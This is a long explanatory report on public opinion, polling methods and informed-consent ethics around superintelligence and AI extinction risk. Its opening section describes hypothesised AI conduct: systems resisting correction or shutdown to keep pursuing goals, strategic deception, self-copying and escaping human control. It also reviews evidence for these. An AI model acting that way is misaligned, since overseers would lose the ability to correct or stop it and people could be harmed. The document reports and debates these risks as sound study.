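# What the public and lawmakers understand about advanced AI risks, and how it affects the policies they support

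## What are people being warned about, and how are their views measured?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they intend to build it. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some AI company executives have warned the public and lawmakers that such a system could escape human control and, in the worst case, kill everyone. Pollsters, academics and campaign groups have tried to measure how much of this people believe, and whether those who believe it want governments to slow or stop the development of superintelligence.

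### Loss of control and extinction

People have lost control of an AI system when they can no longer correct or stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by an international group of experts, reserves the term "loss of control" for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so a chatbot that threatens its user does not count. People can lose control passively, by handing over more decisions to AI than they can supervise. The warnings mostly concern active loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people overseeing it. Extinction risk is the possibility of the most severe outcome, in which advanced AI causes the death of all humans.

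The argument that an AI might resist its makers starts from how engineers build these systems. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers until the system performs well, and the result is largely opaque even to the people who ran the process. They cannot look up the system's goals or set them by hand, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. So a system can end up with a goal slightly different from the intended one. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That is harmless in a game, but it becomes worrying when combined with what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that a system will usually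 achieve more of any goal by acquiring resources, staying switched on and preventing interference. A sufficiently goal-directed system therefore has a reason to resist correction, even without malice, and if it is far more capable than the people trying to correct it, they will probably fail. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want an international halt, think the AI might then kill humans to stop them building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

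The experimental evidence for loss of control is weaker than the argument for it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception and the ability to copy oneself to new computers. Its overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Deception had the broadest support. The two studies of self-copying conflicted, and the evidence was slightly against AI systems knowing what they are and when someone is testing them. No study showed convincingly that its results would hold outside the laboratory. Three of the six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so their caution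 about the evidence probably deserves some extra weight.

They looked only at systems available up to mid-2025, which are now old. By late 2026, AI systems carry out long software tasks on their own and produce new results in mathematics and physics, though none is a superintelligence. Progress has been fastest on tasks where success is easy to check. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. It also reports that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for one of its tests.

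Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A mean so far above the median indicates that a minority gave very high numbers. The question also combines extinction with a permanent loss of power, and a respondent might well rate the two differently. Some people at AI companies give estimates above the median. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

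### The two statements

Two short texts come up repeatedly in polls and in meetings with lawmakers. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the earlier one, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. It is one sentence long and states that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", in the same way as pandemics and nuclear war.

The one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk gets its force from who signed it. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive and both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head companies building advanced AI, also signed, as did Bill Gates, US congressman Ted Lieu and former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid. The Center for AI Safety's *AI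 Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that organisers confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, and that the leaders of Meta had not signed. People who brief lawmakers like to open with the statement because a warning signed by the industry's own leaders is hard to dismiss.

The sentence does not recommend a policy, though. Someone who signed it could favour strict regulation, more research funding, or building the technology first because they believe others would be more careless. Altman and Amodei both signed it and continued to build the technology.

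The second text is solely about policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". A short preamble lists the reasons for concern, with extinction last, after economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security. Someone can therefore sign the statement without believing that AI might kill everyone.

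Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the rest of the list looks very different from that of 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's launch release (now dated March 2026 on its website), names the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. It also lists Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; Prince Harry and Meghan; evangelical leaders; an adviser to the Pope; and five Nobel laureates. It names no head of a leading AI company. Members of the public could also sign on the site, and the total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatures show that the coalition is broad,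 but not what share of the public agrees with it, because people who sign petitions choose themselves.

Supporters also interpret the demand in different ways. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and signed both texts, described the 2025 statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. A poll respondent who sees the word "prohibition" may expect something stricter.

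### The case against the warnings

Some critics think the extinction scenario is speculation that its advocates have never fully worked out. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, makes this argument in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He expects superintelligent machines eventually and thinks AI is already doing harm. But he sees no sign that machines are trying to take over, and he asks how, even if they were, a motive and superior intelligence would lead to the death of every human. He writes that he has never seen a sophisticated answer. His objection is to the last step, from loss of control to extinction, so it doesn't rule out lesser catastrophes.

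Others look at who gains from these warnings. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that the warning can be both sincere and an advertisement. Investors have staked enormous sums on AI, and a technology that could end civilisation sounds powerful enough to justify them. Richard Seymour argued this more harshly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), adding that the extinction story distracts from damage AI does now. Ball also traced the story to the industry in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

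The argument that warnings are hype is a decent reason to discount one from a chief executive. It is weaker against a retired professor like Hinton, and it doesn't fit well with the 2025 statement, whose signatories want to forbid the product. It also doesn't settle whether a warning is true, as Serazio acknowledges: "The risks can be real, as can the rewards." Marcus believes the company staff are sincere, but objects that their talk has made the companies richer and more powerful.

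Kapoor and colleagues disagree on different grounds. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful work lies in making trials faster without making them less safe. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake of imagining a superintelligence that easily overcomes such obstacles. They would put more effort into reforming institutions and into resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm, and would treat the alignment of AI systems with human intentions as one defence among several. The disagreement seems to be about whether institutions would slow down an advanced AI system, since clinical trials slow down drug companies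 that obey the law, while people who fear loss of control are imagining an AI system that doesn't obey it.

### Belief, support and salience

A study of public opinion might measure whether people believe in the risk, whether they support a given policy, or how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues, which researchers call salience. A person's answer on one of these doesn't determine their answer on the others. Someone can think catastrophe unlikely and still want a halt because they regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, as Scher and colleagues do. Another person may think catastrophe likely but oppose a halt for fear that a rival country would carry on. Many people also tell pollsters that they favour a prohibition but don't think about it again, even when they vote.

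Pollsters have put the 2023 statement to respondents word for word, but the answers don't cleanly measure perceived risk, policy support or salience. Agreeing with the statement means accepting that there is some risk, without saying how large, and doesn't commit the respondent to any policy. Agreement is also a weak measure of salience, despite the words "global priority", because nobody has to rank AI against wages or housing, or give anything up for it. Pollsters can measure salience better by asking people to name the country's most important problems without prompting them, or to choose between candidates who differ on several issues at once.

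### Four ways of finding out

An opinion poll puts the same questions to a sample of the population. If the sample is representative, the poll can show roughly how the whole public would answer those questions that week. Pew Research Center, which runs many of the best-known American surveys, warns in its guide to writing questions that the choice of answers, how they are described and even their order can all shift results. People also tend to pick "agree", "true" or "yes" whatever the question, a habit that *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* documents for political beliefs. This can inflate support for a statement when people can only agree or disagree with it. When the firm YouGov put the 2023 sentence to 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 70% agreed, and this habit probably accounts for some of that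 70%.

People also make errors when they interpret polls. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement, 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone who didn't choose the status quo as an opponent of such a race, which is a different question.

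Some researchers survey the same people before and after a talk or a text to see what changes their minds, which a single poll cannot show. Kestin and Soares did this at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist, then put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. Newcomers' estimates changed most. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, but the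 group is too small to show much. Agreement with the 2023 sentence rose from 93% to 96%, though it started so high that it had little room to rise.

These people had chosen to attend an evening about the end of humanity, and one of the two researchers was the man on stage. Both researchers acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and may have felt social pressure to report more worry. A more serious problem is that there was no comparison group, so the study can't show whether the arguments or something else changed the answers. *8.1 One-Group Designs*, a textbook chapter, lists some other possible causes. Respondents may take a questionnaire less seriously the second time, and people with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when measured again. The second effect, at least, would have lowered this audience's scores.

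Survey experiments measure the effect of a warning about AI by splitting respondents at random into two groups. One group reads the warning, the other reads something neutral or nothing, and the researcher compares their answers. Because the groups are formed at random, the difference between their answers reflects the effect of the warning plus random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains. The result applies to that text and that sample, and usually to answers given within minutes of reading. Testing whether the effect lasts a month or survives a rebuttal requires another experiment.

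Randomisation does not remove demand effects, which occur when respondents guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Someone who has just read three paragraphs about extinction can guess that the researcher expects them to be more worried. The evidence is fairly reassuring. Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson, in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them the study's purpose, which generally did not change the results. A review of the wider literature by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concluded that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. However, findings from anonymous online questionnaires may not apply in a lecture hall, and still less in a lawmaker's meeting with a campaigner.

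In a deliberative forum, organisers recruit a group of citizens, often by lot so that the group resembles the population. Participants get balanced reading, access to experts who disagree, and hours or days to talk before they state their views. This design comes closer than any other to showing what people would think if they had time to consider the issue. The results depend heavily on who picks the experts and writes the reading. Unless the organisers also question a similar group who did not take part, the forum has the same weakness as any before-and-after study. By the end, participants also know far more about AI than the voters they were chosen to resemble, so their conclusions are a poor guide to what the public thinks now.

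## What would informed consent to advanced AI require?

Even if a perfectly designed poll found that most people wanted superintelligence built, it would be unclear whether they had consented to it, because consent is an act rather than a state of mind like wanting. Medical ethics has the most developed account of the difference. Doctors and researchers must obtain informed consent before most serious interventions, and philosophers have argued for about fifty years over what makes it valid. Critics of AI companies often borrow the term, usually without asking how much of the medical standard applies to a whole population.

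### The five elements

Bioethicists usually break informed consent into five parts: disclosure of the relevant facts, the patient's understanding of them, voluntariness (nobody else controls the decision), competence to decide, and the consent itself. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, accept these as parts of consent but not as a definition of it. For them the core is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally gives someone permission to carry out a proposal, with a substantial understanding of it and without being controlled by others. Merely going along with a doctor's suggestion doesn't qualify. Someone who meets the same conditions but says no has given an informed refusal.

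Doctors often forget that informed consent includes the patient's authorisation. In a 1982 survey by the pollsters Louis Harris and Associates, only 26% of American physicians mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment when asked what informed consent meant. Most seemed to think it meant telling patients things. The same mistake is easy to make about AI. A company that publishes a frank report on the dangers of its technology has disclosed information, but people who read the report have not authorised anything by doing so.

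An autonomous authorisation can also fail to meet an institution's rules for consent, and consent that meets the rules may not be autonomous. A thoughtful 16-year-old may understand an operation and freely agree to it, yet the hospital may still have to treat the agreement as invalid. An adult who signs the form without reading it may count as having consented. Similarly, a parliament could follow correct procedure in passing a law that permits superintelligence even if most of its members had little idea what they were permitting.

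None of these elements has to be met perfectly. Doctors have to disclose only "material" risks, the ones a reasonable patient needs to understand to choose among the alternatives. The standard also varies with the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that a nurse needs very little formal consent to take blood. It concludes that the requirement gets stricter as an intervention becomes riskier, more consequential and more controversial, and when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and little supervision. Building a superintelligence would rank high on nearly all of these factors, so if the medical model applies to it at all, the strict version of the requirement applies.

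### A drug trial and a training run

In a first-in-human trial, researchers give a drug to people for the first time, usually after testing it on animals. A healthy volunteer in such a trial faces a risk that nobody can measure well, and so does a citizen whose country hosts a company about to train what it expects to be a superintelligence. This makes the trial a fairer comparison than a routine operation.

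Researchers have to tell a volunteer in a drug trial about its purpose and methods, the known risks and the alternatives. They may also have to admit that they don't know what the drug does in humans. Bioethicists generally accept that the volunteer can still give informed consent if the researchers don't know because the science is at an early stage, but not if they hide what they do know.

Citizens have to piece together the facts about advanced AI from the news, advertising and whatever the companies publish. A reasonable citizen would presumably want to know how likely the developers think a disaster is, who could stop a training run, and what would happen if the company didn't go ahead. In *Crossed Wires*, a 2026 Daily Maverick column on AI and consent, Steven Boykey Sidley quotes Tristan Harris, a campaigner on technology ethics, as saying that the leaders of the top AI companies privately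 see an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that humanity gets wiped out. Harris's figures are second-hand and probably make the leaders' opinions sound more uniform than they are. But if the leaders believe anything close to this, it is hard to think of a risk more relevant to consent.

Disclosure often fails to produce understanding, even in medicine. Many volunteers in clinical trials don't understand the statistics, or don't realise that they might receive a placebo. Many also assume that the trial is designed for their benefit, when its aim is to gain knowledge. Researchers call this error the therapeutic misconception. Longer consent forms can make these misunderstandings worse. A citizen could make a similar mistake by picturing superintelligence as a better version of today's chatbots. Adequate understanding would include knowing that developers cannot simply set such a system's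 goals, that experts disagree widely about the danger, and that people might be unable to switch the system off, but it wouldn't require knowing how to program. A doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a crucial risk is expected to explain it again, whereas pollsters normally record an answer without correcting the misunderstanding behind it.

Voluntariness is harder to judge. Ethics committees worry that payment will cloud volunteers' judgement, but philosophers who have studied this tend to think it happens less often than the committees fear. The philosophers disagree more about "no choice" situations, such as when a poor man can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky study. Nobody has threatened him, but he has no decent alternative. The bioethicists Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer argue that consent is insufficiently voluntary only when the offer itself unfairly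 takes options away, as a robber's does.

Citizens often hear that superintelligence is coming anyway and that a rival country will build it if theirs doesn't. If that is true whatever AI companies do, agreeing to build it first is like taking an unpleasant medicine because the disease is worse. When the companies that cite the race are also driving it, agreeing is closer to handing over money in a robbery, because the pressure to agree comes from those seeking the agreement.

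The competence requirement seems easier to meet. A drug trial volunteer must be able to weigh information and reach a decision but needs no training in pharmacology, and most adult citizens would meet the same standard. However, a runaway AI system would also endanger children and people with severe dementia, who could not consent to a drug trial themselves. Even within one country, proxies would have to consent for them.

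The volunteer signs a form that covers one particular trial and can leave at any point, while the citizen signs nothing. People can consent without saying so where everyone knows the convention, as when a patient holds out an arm for the needle, but no convention treats failing to object to a training run as approving it. Leaving is an even bigger problem, because nobody could leave a world in which people have lost control of a superintelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may be unable to waive the right not to be put into a trial they cannot leave. If so, consent would be a problem even for an enthusiastic citizen who understood everything.

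### Why a population is not a patient

A drug trial can go ahead without the people who refuse to take part, because the drug's risks fall mostly on those who take it. Nobody can build a superintelligence that affects only the people who agreed to it. If everyone affected could refuse as a patient can, one person in eight billion could block the project, however large its benefits. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, gives this as a reason not to apply informed consent directly to new technologies. He adds that it may be impossible even to identify everyone whom a technology will affect. Governments already impose some risks without individual consent. For example, they change traffic rules in ways that alter how many people die on the roads, without asking each driver's permission.

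People abroad have no vote in the country where an AI system is trained. One response is to give governments duties towards them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, and faults existing rules for addressing separate problems such as privacy and discrimination without treating AI as an existential threat. Such a duty would protect foreigners without asking for their consent.

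Future people can't be asked for their consent either. Doctors who treat an unconscious stranger act on what the patient would probably have wanted, and they are usually right because most people want to be saved. Guessing what future generations would want is much harder, and unlike a patient who wakes up, they can't correct a wrong guess in time. They presumably wouldn't want to inherit a world that humans no longer control, but they might also regret a prohibition that had delayed cures by decades.

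### New technology as a social experiment

Van de Poel argues that releasing a new technology is an experiment on society and deserves ethical scrutiny similar to that of a medical experiment. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, introduces this view by contrasting the iPhone, which Steve Jobs launched without trials of its effects on society, with a new cancer drug, which would have needed about a decade of testing.

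Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits. A new bridge of a familiar design is not experimental. Nuclear power has run for more than fifty years, but storing its waste for up to 10,000 years is still experimental. Better forecasting helps only up to a point, because early on people can still change a technology but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is often too entrenched to change. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the control dilemma, in 1980. Van de Poel favors introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and correcting mistakes.

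Others had already proposed informed consent as the ethical test for such experiments. In their engineering ethics textbook, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger suggested a version for cases where nobody can identify each affected person. Someone would publish the information a rational person needs, in understandable form, and a group representing people with similar interests and exposure would consent on their behalf. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous brings back the veto problem, and that it is doubtful whether majority approval still counts as informed consent. He adds that for a truly new technology, the information a rational person needs may not exist yet.

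He therefore derives 16 conditions from the four principles that bioethicists use for research on humans (avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and be just). He splits consent into several conditions: the subjects must receive information, "democratically legitimized bodies" must approve the experiment, and the subjects must be able to influence it and to withdraw. Because a majority might sacrifice a minority, he also asks for a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, extra protection for vulnerable people, and compensation for irreversible harm. He doesn't mean the conditions as a checklist, and a strong enough moral reason can override any of them.

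Van de Poel had technologies such as swarm robots and self-driving vehicles in mind. For superintelligence, a legislative vote could meet the condition of democratic approval, but loss of control would violate several others. Nobody could stop the experiment or leave it, and if it ended in extinction, nobody would be left to compensate or to learn from the error.

In his paper, he also warns that attempts to anticipate the future can focus attention on scenarios that are "morally thrilling but very unlikely". His example is grey goo, the idea that tiny self-replicating robots might consume the planet. Gary Marcus, who doubts that AI will kill everyone, could reasonably put human extinction from AI in the same category. Whether it belongs there depends on how likely loss of control is, which we can't estimate from a theory of consent.

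### Who could decide for everyone?

Elected representatives are the obvious candidates to consent on the public's behalf, but political theorists disagree about whether they should act as delegates or trustees. A delegate votes as constituents would want, while a trustee uses their own judgement on constituents' behalf, as Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would. The difference affects who has to be informed. If lawmakers are delegates, their votes on superintelligence are only as informed as the public is, so polls of public understanding are directly relevant. If they are trustees, the public can know rather little, but lawmakers must understand the risk themselves for their consent to be informed.

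Representatives may also be limited in what they can give up on citizens' behalf. Democracies delegate many decisions, but they don't let citizens give up the right to vote altogether. A law that allowed developers to build an uncontrollable system could have a similar effect, because no later parliament could undo the result. This objection is much weaker when the law permits a system that people could reliably shut down.

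Some theories of legitimacy require less than each person's consent. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which examines whether a superintelligence could ever have a legitimate role in government, draws on several of them. For John Rawls, political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and officials must justify their use of power with reasons those citizens can follow. Thomas Christiano requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. Under either view, someone can lose a vote and still accept the outcome, but a government would have to give its citizens more than an assurance that the engineers are competent.

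A referendum would at least let the public clearly authorise or refuse advanced AI. Sidley wants one because he believes the public has a right to a say in how a system that shapes billions of lives is governed. He concedes several objections, including China, underinformed voters and the constitution, and admits he has no idea what the ballot would ask. The wording is a serious problem because a question such as "Should companies build superintelligence?" leaves out safety conditions, rival countries and who would decide whether the conditions had been met. The United States, home to many of the leading companies, also has no procedure for a national referendum.

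The Statement on Superintelligence makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting its proposed ban. This resembles medical consent in that the default is no until people agree. But the statement doesn't specify who would measure buy-in or how much of it would count as strong. Buy-in also sounds more like an attitude than an authorisation, so a large and stable majority in the polls might qualify even if nobody had formally decided anything.

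AI companies have occasionally offered to seek the public's consent themselves. In 2016 Sam Altman of OpenAI told *The New Yorker* that the company was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a fierce 2026 attack on the industry, points out that no such board exists. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the heads of AI companies may now be best placed to run a worldwide deliberation, using their own models, though it accepts that the result would have limited legitimacy. The companies may well have the reach, but they would be running the process that decides whether their own project has permission. Medical ethicists want stricter consent when there is this kind of conflict of interest.

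### Do the people building AI need permission at all?

People consent to an action as it is described to them, so someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet has not agreed to the creation of a system that outperforms all humans, just as a patient who agrees to a blood test has not agreed to surgery. Some defenders of the companies say people have already consented because enormous numbers of them use AI products every day. That use does show that people find the products useful, and it may be all the consent an ordinary purchase requires. Some of these users, though, would rather not use AI at all and do so because they fear falling behind at work.

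After Facebook altered users' news feeds for a psychology experiment, critics asked whether accepting the terms of service amounted to informed consent, as *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* recounts. That experiment involved only Facebook's own users, but even people who have never used an AI product would be exposed to a superintelligence.

The claim that the public is too ignorant to decide goes back to Plato, who argued that the sick should go to a physician and that people who need governing should go to someone able to govern. The medical half of this comparison no longer holds, because a patient with no medical training can now overrule any number of specialists. One reason is that specialists know what a treatment is likely to do but have no special expertise in what the patient cares about.

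*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) shows that even the definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans in all areas, contain choices about what matters. OpenAI defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work", which gives unpaid work less weight. Other researchers leave out physical tasks. The paper argues that the public should have a say in these choices because they are political, although companies tend to present them as technical.

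Ignorance is still a problem when the question is factual. A common defence of majority rule relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If 1,001 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74% of the time, and adding voters improves the odds. If each has a 49% chance, the majority will be right only about 26% of the time, and adding voters makes things worse. Voters also aren't independent if they have all seen the same misleading headline. A vote is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how likely AI is to escape control.

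Even so, people's ignorance about AI is a poor reason to go ahead without asking them. A surgeon whose patient doesn't understand an operation has to explain it better and can't treat the confusion as permission. Doctors also generally respect a refusal based on a misunderstanding, although an agreement based on one may be invalid. This applies only partly to AI, because a confused patient who refuses treatment mostly harms themselves, while a confused electorate that refuses AI could deprive other people of real benefits.

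Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has worked on AI safety for many years, argues that nobody can consent to superintelligence, however well informed they are. In a podcast quoted in the LessWrong post *top 10 most compelling arguments against superintelligent ai*, he says that consent requires people to understand what they are consenting to, and that nobody can understand a system that is unexplainable and unpredictable. He concludes that "this experiment can never be run ethically".

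Yampolskiy's argument seems too strong, because it would also rule out first-in-human trials. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when the person doesn't understand everything that ought to have been disclosed. Their paper opens with a 1963 case in which researchers at a Brooklyn hospital injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. Hiding a known fact like this is very different from openly saying that nobody knows. Other philosophers think people can validly agree to something they know they don't fully understand. Volunteers in first-in-human trials do this, and so, arguably, does anyone who decides to have a child.

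Yampolskiy makes a better argument in the same podcast. The host said he wouldn't drink from a cup with a 1% chance of killing him, even for a billion dollars. Yampolskiy replied that with superintelligence everyone would die, so the drinker doesn't get to choose the odds for the rest of us. An informed adult can accept that kind of risk only for themselves.

Another objection is that most technologies never needed anyone's consent. Nobody voted on the printing press or the telegraph, and requiring a vote would have stopped a great deal of progress. The usual reply is that few inventions could kill everyone, and that governments have restricted some of the most dangerous ones through agreements such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The Ash Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, cites human cloning as proof that societies can slow or stop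 a technology, and wants the public to decide whether to build AGI at all before debating guardrails.

These precedents show that limits are possible, but they are weak evidence for a tradition of public consent. Diplomats negotiated the treaties, and the biologists who agreed on restrictions for genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975 mostly talked to one another. Someone could accept all of these precedents and still conclude that experts and officials should decide what to do about superintelligence too.

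A prohibition also raises a consent problem, because it would impose costs on people who never agreed to it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the international halt they propose would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian governments. A halt lasting decades could also mean that a patient with an incurable disease dies before a treatment exists.

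Medicine offers a partial answer. Patients have a strong right to refuse treatment but a much weaker right to demand it, which is why someone on an organ waiting list can't insist on the next kidney. Medicine also accepts that a useful drug may never reach patients because nobody will volunteer for the dangerous trial. On this view, the person who wants to intervene needs permission. But a ban also interferes with people, because enforcing it takes inspectors and penalties. A fairer conclusion is that both building superintelligence and banning it need some legitimate collective decision. The case for putting the heavier burden on building is that a later government could lift a ban, though too late for people who died waiting for the benefits it delayed, but couldn't reverse extinction or a permanent loss of control.

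The last objection is a practical one, that one country's refusal doesn't bind another, so a country that says no may still face the same risk from someone else's system. Yampolskiy answers that it makes no difference who builds an uncontrolled superintelligence, and that rival governments would stop too if they understood this. His answer works only if those governments share his view that control is impossible. A government that thinks it has a fair chance of controlling the system still has a reason to race, which is why Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement with verification.

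The objection that a rival would build advanced AI anyway doesn't remove the need for consent. A surgeon can't operate on an unwilling patient just because another surgeon would have. But rivals do affect how much a country would gain by refusing, so voters need to know about them before they answer. A person may sensibly want their own country to stop if others do, and to continue if they don't. If a poll's only question is "Do you support a ban?", this person can't state that condition, and will be counted as a supporter or an opponent largely by chance.

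### What to look for in the evidence

These questions apply to support for a prohibition as much as to support for building superintelligence.

1. Have people heard about the main risks, the expected benefits and the alternatives, and did any of it come from someone with no stake in their answer?
2. Can they explain in their own words what superintelligence is and what could go wrong, or do they only recognise the phrase?
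3. Do they hold the same view after they have heard the best counterarguments, and again some weeks later?
4. Does their view survive a question that spells out the costs, including the possibility that a rival country carries on?
5. Has anyone with the authority to decide for others made a decision about building superintelligence, knowing that this was what they were deciding?
6. Would development have stopped if they had said no, and could a later public or parliament still reverse a yes?
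7. Did anyone take account of the people who had no vote, such as children and people abroad?

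## What do the public know and want, and has it changed?

Almost every American adult has heard of AI, but most cannot say how developers make it. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 96% had heard at least a little about AI. The share who had heard "a lot" rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, but only to 48% in 2026. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. The most common picture of AI is therefore a program that answers questions, which has little obvious connection to a system that might resist its makers.

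### What people understand

The best test of public understanding is a survey of 2,301 American adults that the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research ran in August 2025. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) analysed the data. About 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Only 39% knew that AI systems learn to write by processing huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers had written rules for them. This mistake matters because people who think programmers wrote the rules will naturally assume that programmers can rewrite any dangerous ones.

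People did even worse when asked what a chatbot does as it answers. Only 28% chose the correct option, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned, while 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Random guessing among the four options would have produced 25%. Regular users did no better, at 27%, which suggests that people learn very little about how AI works from using it regularly. Some of the wrong answers are understandable, since many chatbots now search the web before replying. A person could also have a sensible view of the risks without knowing anything about word prediction.

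Similarly, YouGov (2026) found in April that 34% of Americans, and 41% of those who use AI daily, could identify what "LLM" stands for (large language model, the technology behind chatbots).

Many people say they don't know much about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone in March 2026 and found that 45% felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, while 19% felt they knew hardly anything. Half of those who claimed a great deal of knowledge were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who claimed hardly any. The gap narrows to 79% against 70% when those who were somewhat concerned are included. Feeling knowledgeable therefore seems to be linked more to how concerned people are than to whether they are concerned at all. Worried people may also read more about AI, and self-ratings don't measure what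 people actually know.

Pollsters rarely, if ever, ask whether people know the word "superintelligence" or can explain it. They usually define it in the question, so the answers measure how people react to that definition. Respondents also have to imagine something far beyond what many of them think AI can do. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,110 adult citizens in which 33% thought AI was better than people at questions requiring complex reasoning and 28% thought it was worse.

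### Slow down or stop?

When pollsters offer "slow" and "stop" as separate answers, more Americans choose "slow". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), which has the same title as the March poll, gave adults four options for what US companies should do. Forty-seven percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worry that AI models will harm people on their own initiative.

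Quinnipiac found that 77% want to slow or stop AI, including 30% who want to stop it. A campaigner and an opponent could each cite one of these figures accurately and give very different impressions of public opinion. Even the 30% chose a pause that would end once someone could evaluate the systems, rather than a permanent ban.

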